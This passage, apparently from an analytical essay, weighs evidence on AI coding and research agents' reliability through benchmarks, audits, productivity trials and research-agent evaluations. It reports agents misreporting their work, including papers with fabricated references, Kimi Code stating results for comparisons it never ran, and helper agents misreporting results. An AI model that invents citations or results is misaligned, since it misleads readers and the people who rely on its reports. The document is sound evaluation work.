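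| Data | Average gap, points | Yearly widening of the gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, which was not the leading model | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

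The gap is large in every row, but the trend reverses for scikit-learn and nearly disappears when GPT-5 is excluded. METR calls the trend only weak evidence.

Even if the difference in trend is real, the quality of passing changes could have stayed the same while their number grew. By METR's counts, the automated scores rose from about 32% to 66% over some 15 months. If maintainers would have accepted 58% of passing changes throughout, after adjustment, the accepted share would have risen from 19% to 38%. The gap between the automated score and the accepted share would then have widened by about 11 points a year, slightly more than METR found.

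The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws the much stronger conclusion from the same data that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. The author based this on the look of the graph and a comparison of three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. The author removed one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the steady rise, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change.

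The test is too weak to show this. Its squared errors correspond to typical misses of 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, so the three descriptions performed almost equally well. Each merge rate comes from about 95 attempts and has a standard error of around six points after adjustment, so a moderate improvement across five models could easily go undetected. With so few models, the method also tends to favour the simplest description, because a sloping line can miss badly when predicting the first or last point. Here it selected a constant merge rate for the whole period, even though METR saw a large increase between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

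A flat merge rate can also hide progress. If an agent's rejected work used to fail the tests and now fails only on style, the agent has improved even though its merge rate is the same. In a postscript, the blog's author mentions reports of another jump in ability after Sonnet 4.5, but rightly notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for the newer models.

### When the benchmark is wrong

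METR's study suggests that automated graders are too lenient, but they can also be too harsh. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create two years earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision by citing an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

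The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a problem from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", which isn't named in the instructions, so an agent that fixes the problem but uses another name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for things that weren't in the instructions. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three, so agents often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

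The faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If none of them were solvable, a perfect agent would score 84%, just below the 85% that *AI 2027* forecast for mid-2025. This possibility casts doubt on one of the gradings of *AI 2027*. The faulty problems, rather than the agents, may account for part of the "surprisingly slow" progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo noted.

The benchmark can also overstate what agents can do. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score. The problems and their solutions are public, and models have read many of them in training. The tests for one problem required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other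 models about the benchmark, and each could reproduce at least some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail.

METR had found little sign that the tests were too harsh. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one problem. This conflicts with OpenAI's result less than it appears to, because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, and a problem with an unfair test can still receive many wrong answers. METR's sample was also small and not random.

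A rough calculation shows how much the harshness could matter. Suppose 16% of METR's problems had faulty tests, and every agent solved all of these problems correctly but failed the tests. If maintainers accepted these solutions at the same adjusted rate as the others, the agents' adjusted score would rise from 33% to about 43%. This would still be 15 percentage points below the automated score, even under assumptions that strongly favour the agents.

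OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic problems, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then confirmed 200 of them as broken, while teams of five engineers confirmed 249.

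Some faults make the benchmark too easy, because its tests sometimes check so little of the requested feature that an unfinished solution passes. The engineers picked this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the best agent failed fewer than 20% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests were lenient or it guessed what they required.

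OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks and may have reasons to prefer other benchmarks, but it published worked examples from the first audit that anyone can check. The audits weaken arguments on both sides of the forecast, because an 80% score doesn't show that an agent would produce acceptable work on 80% of similar tasks, and the remaining 20% aren't necessarily the agent's failures. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal either kind of error.

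### Trials with and without AI

Most programmers check and correct an agent's work, so they may care more about whether it saves them time than about its success rate. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI saves time in a randomized trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

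The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast that AI would shorten the tasks by almost 40%.

This result measures a person and an AI tool together, and many different levels of reliability could have produced it. Suppose a task takes time T by hand. A developer spends time c giving it to an agent and checking the result, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the developer starts again by hand. The expected time is then

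c + (1 − p) × T

The agent saves time only if p is greater than c/T. If a two-hour task takes half an hour to delegate and check, the agent needs to succeed more than 25% of the time. The trial's 19% slowdown is equally consistent with a 21% success rate if delegating and checking take 40% as long as the task, and a 61% success rate if they take 80% as long. Developers who know a project thoroughly can often fix a problem quickly themselves, so checking the agent's work takes longer relative to the task.

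The trial therefore shows that tools with impressive benchmark scores could waste an expert's time, which is consistent with the forecast, but not that agents usually failed. It also shows that people are poor judges of whether the tools save them time. After weeks of experience, the developers' estimates were about 39 percentage points too optimistic, which is a good reason to distrust verdicts on agents that rest on users' impressions, whether favourable or not.

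The effect of AI tools on speed depends heavily on the setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task in the summer of 2024. They estimated that AI features shortened the work by about 21%, but the margin of error was wide, and they cautioned that the figure might not hold for other tools or later years. A set task gives everyone the same starting point, whereas the open-source developers had years of knowledge that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues likewise don't claim that the slowdown they found applies to other kinds of programming.

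METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. The follow-up report by METR (2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

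METR doesn't trust these estimates, because some of the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that an AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

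Unlike cherry-picking demonstrations, this selection probably made AI look less useful than it was. METR believes that AI saved developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, and its progress report describes the newer models as a cause of "material acceleration". The trial alone is weak evidence for that. Developers who refused paid work rather than do without AI must find it useful, though not necessarily reliable.

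### One company's attempt to double its output

A field study can include people who would refuse to take part in a trial. In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's labels.

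| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. That figure includes the effects of other changes at the company, so He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to coworkers in the same months. This comparison gave their main estimate, that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though they think these methods understate gains that grow with experience. They regard their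 figures as an upper limit for other companies, because this one was enthusiastic about AI and put no limits on spending.

The increase doesn't seem to come from developers gaming the target. Pull requests became larger, which would be unlikely if developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

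Whether the extra code worked matters more for the forecast. Developers sometimes "revert" (undo) a merged change, often because it caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If agents had been producing code that broke soon after release, developers would probably have reverted more of it. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

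These results are good evidence against a collapse in quality, but they show little about how often the agents fail. If a developer throws away two bad attempts by an agent and submits the third, the company's records show one successful pull request, so the success rate in those records is closer to pass@3 than pass@1. Even among submitted pull requests, the share that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Because the number of pull requests also doubled, unmerged ones rose from about two to nearly seven per developer each month.

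The revert rate could also miss slower damage. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same analysis. He and his colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. Reverts also don't capture code that works now but will be hard to change later, which was one of the main complaints of METR's maintainers. There were also fewer reviewers per pull request to find faults, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The company relied on AI reviewers to make up the difference.

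A merge therefore no longer shows that a maintainer read the change, as it did in METR's study. Public data have the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very active people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review.

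Comparing agents' merge rates with people's has another weakness, because people choose which jobs to give an agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, and that those from OpenAI's Codex merged fastest. It suggests that developers may use Codex for simpler, better-defined work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and concluded that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a pull request merged. An agent's merge rate could therefore rise because better programmers had started using it.

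He and colleagues' findings fit the part of the forecast about adoption very well, since this company doubled its output while people checked, filtered and corrected the agents' work. Highly reliable agents could also have produced this result. The decline in human review suggests that the company came to trust the agents more, or that it had too few reviewers to maintain the earlier level of review.

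The gain was also larger in newer code repositories. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, which took place in large, mature projects.

### From more code to more software

An agent could help people write far more code without producing much more software that anyone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately.

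The study measured commits, the small bundles of changes that developers save as they work. Tools that complete code as a person types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller later in the process. With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and made 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

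Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight (a simplification for illustration), the formula would be

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

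where each quantity starts at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26%, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release.

In four large app stores, the number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a small audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them, because they had no direct measure of quality. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

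Like the trials, this study measures people and agents together. Unreliable agents could contribute to the difference between 180% more commits and 30% more releases, because developers need more time to review code they can't trust. But the gap might be large even if agents were perfectly reliable, because someone still has to decide what to build, and a project may have no reason to publish new versions three times as often. The study is stronger evidence that agents were not yet transforming software production than that they often failed.

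The largest gains may be among people who build AI tools. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each merged pull request without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each day a contributor worked.

On 8.2% of these working days in the second quarter of 2026, engineers produced work that would have taken them more than 24 hours without assistance. The share was 2% a year earlier, though that was only two of 101 days. It was about 1% in the second half of 2025 and 5.1% in early 2026, so nearly all of the increase came after the period that the *AI 2027* sentence describes.

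The estimates could be far from the truth. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch AI had no human completion times to check them against. It treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or found a simpler approach. The contributors are also experts in the tool they were building, so other programmers might gain much less.

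Epoch AI included only merged pull requests, so its analysis can't show how many attempts the engineers rejected or how much they rewrote. Still, the trend makes it harder to defend the version of the forecast in which agents in 2026 fail so often that checking their work takes more time than using them saves.

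## Research agents judged by experts and by proof checkers

*AI 2027* described the research agents of mid-2025 as spending half an hour searching the web to answer a question. By 2026, companies and academics were using the same name for agents that run experiments, write papers or prove theorems. These are very different jobs, and an agent that does one well may do another very badly.

A search agent can get the facts wrong, or it can cite sources that don't exist or don't support its claims. The GAIA questions described earlier partly test whether an agent gets the facts right, and GPT-5.5 got more than a third of them wrong. But GAIA answers are short, and people often want a full report with citations.

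In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in 117 papers that agents had written. They found at least one fake reference in 8% of the papers by OpenAI's Codex, 36% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code and 72% of those by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. They counted a reference as fake if the work didn't exist, its authors were invented, or its bibliographic details were wrong.

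A paper counted if it had even one such reference, so the error rate per reference could be much lower. If every paper has 30 references, and each reference has an independent 1.5% chance of being fake, about 36% of papers will contain at least one fake. These agents were writing papers, not answering users' questions, so the rates may not apply to search agents. Checking that a source exists also doesn't show that it supports the claim.

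### Two questions from unpublished papers

Agents that do original research are harder to grade, because no program can check whether a study is good. Some developers have therefore submitted agents' papers to scientific conferences. In 2025, for example, one of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

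Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that conference reviewing is too random for this purpose. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

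Kirgis and colleagues, whose CRUX project tests agents on long real-world tasks, proposed an alternative called a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the main question of a paper that isn't yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

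They tried this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, is about whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other, from a group that includes researchers at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a change in the data makes such a model less accurate, but not when the change is harmless.

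Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for the chips that run AI experiments, a virtual machine and full access to the web. The deadline was five days. The agents could also have several AI tools review their drafts. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline to six days and ask for a more readable draft.

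The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the one on tables 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa, who reviewed the first, thought the agent had hand-picked its traits and measured them in a way that might be circular. The agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the model by counting words typical of that trait. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

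The agents' engineering was much better. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the scaffold bug. When four rented machines kept crashing, for example, the agent traced the cause to a missing folder. Before the runs, most of the twelve collaborators the team polled had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The rejections surprised them less, because their median estimate of the chance of a favourable review was 30%. Both reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

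### Why the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs. The most basic was poor judgement about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

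The agents rarely backtracked far enough to start again. The one working on tables rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never changed course after that, although it had more than 100 hours left. The agents also managed their resources badly. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

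The agents didn't hide their failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught every case. By the definition of reliability given earlier, this counts in the agents' favour, since a weak paper that openly reports its limits does less harm than a convincing false one. The AI reviewer's repeated rejections might also have warned a user not to trust the papers. But both papers were bad, so these runs can't show whether the reviewer recognises poor work or rejects everything.

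To check whether the model or the scaffold caused the failures, the team gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with the same time and model budget. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found and used a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But the team judged that its experiments were still too small and that it made no new contribution. The OpenClaw bug, which had forced 19 restarts across the two main runs, is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on its own.

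### How much two rejections show

If an agent produces an acceptable paper with probability p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)². At the collaborators' median estimate of 30%, this is 49%, so two rejections were about as likely as not. At 95% confidence, the rejections rule out only success rates above 78%. The logs are more informative than the number of rejections, because similar mistakes appeared in different runs and with a second model. But interpreting logs requires judgement, and the team may have noticed the failures it expected more readily than others.

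The graders weren't neutral. Africa and Nguyen coauthored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who are known to be sceptical about runaway self-improvement in AI and acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that this could have influenced the research. They recruited collaborators who didn't all share their views, and they published the reviews so that others could judge.

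This probably didn't change the verdicts. The agents' own AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and breaking a page limit is an objective fault. The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written code that METR showed them, and ICLR rejects about two-thirds of its submissions. A human researcher with six days to answer the same question might also have been rejected. The evaluation shows that the agents fell short of a high standard, but it doesn't show how they compare with a person given the same time and money.

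### Repeated runs with automatic scores

Automatic scoring makes it much easier to repeat a research task. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five prominent conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. The agent receives the data, some older methods and a scoring program, and must invent a method that beats the older ones. The researchers ran an agent built on GPT-5 three times on each task, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run.

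Only one of the 15 runs beat the best older method, and its average score was also higher than that of the method in the published paper. The task was to identify which parts of a series of measurements had led a model to its prediction. The table gives the two scores that went into that average. Higher scores are better.

| | Best older method | Published method | Successful GPT-5 run |
|---|---|---|---|
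| First score | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 |
| Second score | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.525 |

The agent was 27% ahead of the published method on the first score and 13% behind on the second, for an average lead of 7%. On the second score it also fell short of the older method it had started with. The claim that an agent beat a published result is therefore true, but only because its gain on the first score outweighed its loss on the second.

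Results varied widely between runs. In one task, a model has to learn new categories without forgetting the old ones. GPT-5's best run reached 80% accuracy, but its average over three runs was 31%, compared with 87% for the older method. On some tasks, its best runs reached more than 90% of the published score, but the older methods scored higher. On four of the five tasks, the agent consistently failed to improve on what it had been given.

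Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 didn't help. Garikaparthi and colleagues then gave the agent the main idea behind each published method, without the details. It still didn't reliably beat the older methods, and the researchers concluded that carrying out an idea was a greater obstacle than finding one. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had found the same weakness in earlier agents. Those agents scored 20% to 35% on individual parts of an experiment, such as its design, but produced a complete experiment that ran correctly only 0.5% of the time.

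Kirgis and colleagues found almost the reverse. Their agents handled the engineering well but failed on judgement. Newer models could explain the difference, but so could the budget, which was 300 times larger. ResearchGym also includes runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and by Codex with GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. Neither matched the published result on any of the five tasks. Codex averaged 62% of the published scores, while Claude Code averaged 24% because it produced no valid result on three tasks.

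### One hundred and seventeen papers

Zhang and colleagues, who found the fake references, gave their agents more freedom. Each of the three agents wrote three papers in each of 13 fields of computer science, choosing its own question and running its own experiments. The exercise cost about $1,000, or $9 a paper.

An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above its 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR 2025. But this reviewer is poor at telling good papers from bad ones. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, whereas the gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points.

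When AI reviewers could also see the code and results, scores fell by 0.42 points for Codex and about 0.85 for the other two agents. Two of the study's authors then checked every paper against its files.

| Share of papers with each problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| At least one fake reference | 8% | 36% | 72% |
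| Too little evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |

Some of these failures are more dangerous than others. Codex often ran experiments that were too small, but it usually described them honestly as pilot studies. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for comparisons it had never run, which readers couldn't have detected from the paper alone. An average quality score would hide this difference.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. If the papers were independent attempts with the same chance of success, this would rule out a success rate above about 2.5%, a much tighter limit than the two shadow evaluations provide. But the researchers made this judgment themselves, and their manual check deliberately focused on honesty and accuracy, not on whether the ideas were new. The attempts were also cheap. An agent that spends thousands of dollars on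 a paper might succeed more often, though giving Codex faster chips brought no consistent improvement.

### Research with a number to improve

Agents have done much better when the research has a measurable target. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that automated researchers built on Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each case, the method was further training that improved the relevant test scores without making the model less capable.

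For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, and human researchers closed 20%. If the original score had been 60 out of 100, the agents would have raised it to 94 and the humans to 68. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models more than four times as large.

These results don't contradict the shadow evaluations. The agents could test a method, look at the score and try again, and one good method counted as a success for each behaviour. Ten successes out of ten are therefore closer to pass@k with a large k than to pass^k, and they don't show how many of the agents' ideas failed. The comparison with people may also be uneven, because the agents' 85% came from repeated testing, whereas Anthropic's technical paper describes the comparison as one with ideas from experienced researchers. Anthropic was also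 grading its own model, though its held-out tests make the result more credible.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid progress on work of this kind, but they doubt it will speed up AI research as a whole. Their argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If agents do a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

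overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If agents do half of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends on how much of the work has a measurable target. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended, so their results can't show whether agents are about to transform that research.

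In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means only a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

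An intern in this sense can still need a lot of help. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Since that share excludes failed tasks, agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length alone, which is consistent with the 35% success rate without help that OpenAI estimated for October. Little of the agents' work was high-level planning. They mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments.

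By August, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than ever, and those who used Codex more tended to run more. The company's computing power had also grown a great deal, which eWeek notes makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. The announcement is good evidence that agents help with research at OpenAI, but not that they can do the open-ended part that Kirgis and colleagues tested. OpenAI's definition doesn't require them to do that part.

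### What an accepted result costs

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using if failures are cheap to detect. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and it succeeds with an independent probability p. The user always pays for one attempt and one check. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails and the user is back at the beginning, so the expected cost E of one accepted result satisfies

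E = (a + c) + (1 − p) × E

Solving for E gives

expected cost per accepted result = (attempt cost + checking cost) / success rate

The table shows this for an invented agent that costs $100 per attempt. Checking an attempt costs $1 with a program and $2,000 with an expert. In the last column, the program checks every attempt and the expert reads only the one that passes, so the $2,000 is added only once.

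| Success rate | Program checks | Expert checks every attempt | Program first, then expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $202 | $4,200 | $2,202 |
| 10% | $1,010 | $21,000 | $3,010 |
| 2% | $5,050 | $105,000 | $7,050 |

At a 2% success rate, the expert would read an average of 50 attempts to find a good one, and nearly all of the $105,000 would pay for reading failures. The same agent is affordable if a program discards the failures.

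The value of reliability therefore depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a better agent costs $1,000 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. If a program checks each attempt, an accepted result costs $5,005, almost the same as with the cheap agent that succeeds 2% of the time. If an expert checks each attempt, an accepted result costs $15,000, a seventh as much as with the cheap agent. So users have much more reason to pay for reliability when they depend on experts than when they have a good automatic checker.

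ResearchGym's results take little work to check. Its 15 runs cost at most $150 in model fees and produced one method that beat the older ones. The scoring program identified that method without anyone reading the other 14 runs. A shadow evaluation takes far more work, since each review can take days of an expert's time. If a $3,000 agent wrote an acceptable paper one time in ten, the experts would have to review ten papers on average to find an acceptable one.

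An automated checker helps only if it is accurate. The AI reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested would have accepted 76% of the human papers that ICLR accepted, but also 52% of those that ICLR rejected. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 20 are good, and the reviewer accepts good and bad papers at these rates. About 15 good papers and 510 bad ones would pass, so the share of good papers would rise only from 2% to 3%. An expert would still have to read about 525 papers to find the 15 good ones.

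### Why mathematics looks different

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. The check takes little compute and almost never accepts a false proof, so an agent can produce thousands of wrong proofs without wasting a mathematician's time. This probably explains much of why agents have been more successful in mathematics than in writing papers about AI, where an experiment can run without errors and still be pointless.

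The program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem, because an agent can pass by proving something slightly different and much easier. A mathematician also has to decide whether the result is interesting. People need to do this work only for proofs that pass, as in the last column of the table.

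AI can solve some hard mathematics problems and still have a very low success rate. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems and is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician famous for posing hard questions. On a fixed budget, AI solved two of them, or 3%. Across all attempts, it reportedly solved five, or 7%, at a cost of more than $220,000. That is over $44,000 per solved problem, including the money spent on failed attempts.

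The fixed-budget count is closer to pass@1, and the total is closer to pass@k. An announcement that AI had solved five Erdős problems would be accurate and impressive, but it would omit the 63 that remained unsolved. An agent with this record is very capable but unreliable, much as *AI 2027* described the agents of 2025. The forecast would be harder to defend if an agent with a fixed budget for each problem solved most of a list of such problems that someone else had chosen in advance.

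Even a large number of successes shows little about reliability if the number of attempts is unknown. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that results without one could contain errors. It didn't state how many attempts the model had made. If every manuscript were correct, the model would have needed about 800 attempts at a 90% success rate, or about 72,000 at a 1% success rate. At a hypothetical $100 per attempt, the totals would be about $80,000 and $7.2 million, and a large AI company could afford either.

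## Demonstrations and single long trials

OpenAI didn't publish how many attempts it took to produce its 722 manuscripts, but a mathematician can at least check each proof. Demonstrations of other kinds of work vary much more in what outsiders can check. A promotional clip, such as the animation of ChatGPT agent booking a trip, comes without a cost figure, a record of human help or a product to inspect.

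*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the other extreme, which it calls an open-world evaluation. Evaluators give an agent one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, usually in a real setting such as a live website. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators judge the run mainly by reading the logs of everything the agent did.

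The table lists five trials from early 2026, starting with the one that disclosed least.

| Project | Model | Length of run | Cost of using the model | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool (OpenAI) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 hours | about $200 | Set-up only |
| Web browser (Cursor) | GPT-5.2 | about a week | $10,000–50,000 (outside estimate) | Set-up only |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.6 | two weeks | just under $20,000 | Wrote the tests and monitored |
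| vinext, a web framework (Cloudflare) | Claude | about a week | about $1,100 | Directed the work throughout |
| iPhone app (CRUX) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 minutes, then a ten-day wait | about $1,000 | Five recorded interventions |

Derrick Choi of OpenAI let an agent work on a design tool for 25 hours, and it wrote 35,000 lines of code. He described how the agent planned and checked its work, but Kapoor and colleagues note that he hardly analysed the finished tool and that nobody independent has evaluated it. The trial shows that the agent could keep working for 25 hours, but the quality of the tool is still unknown.

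### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced that its agents had written a web browser from scratch. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

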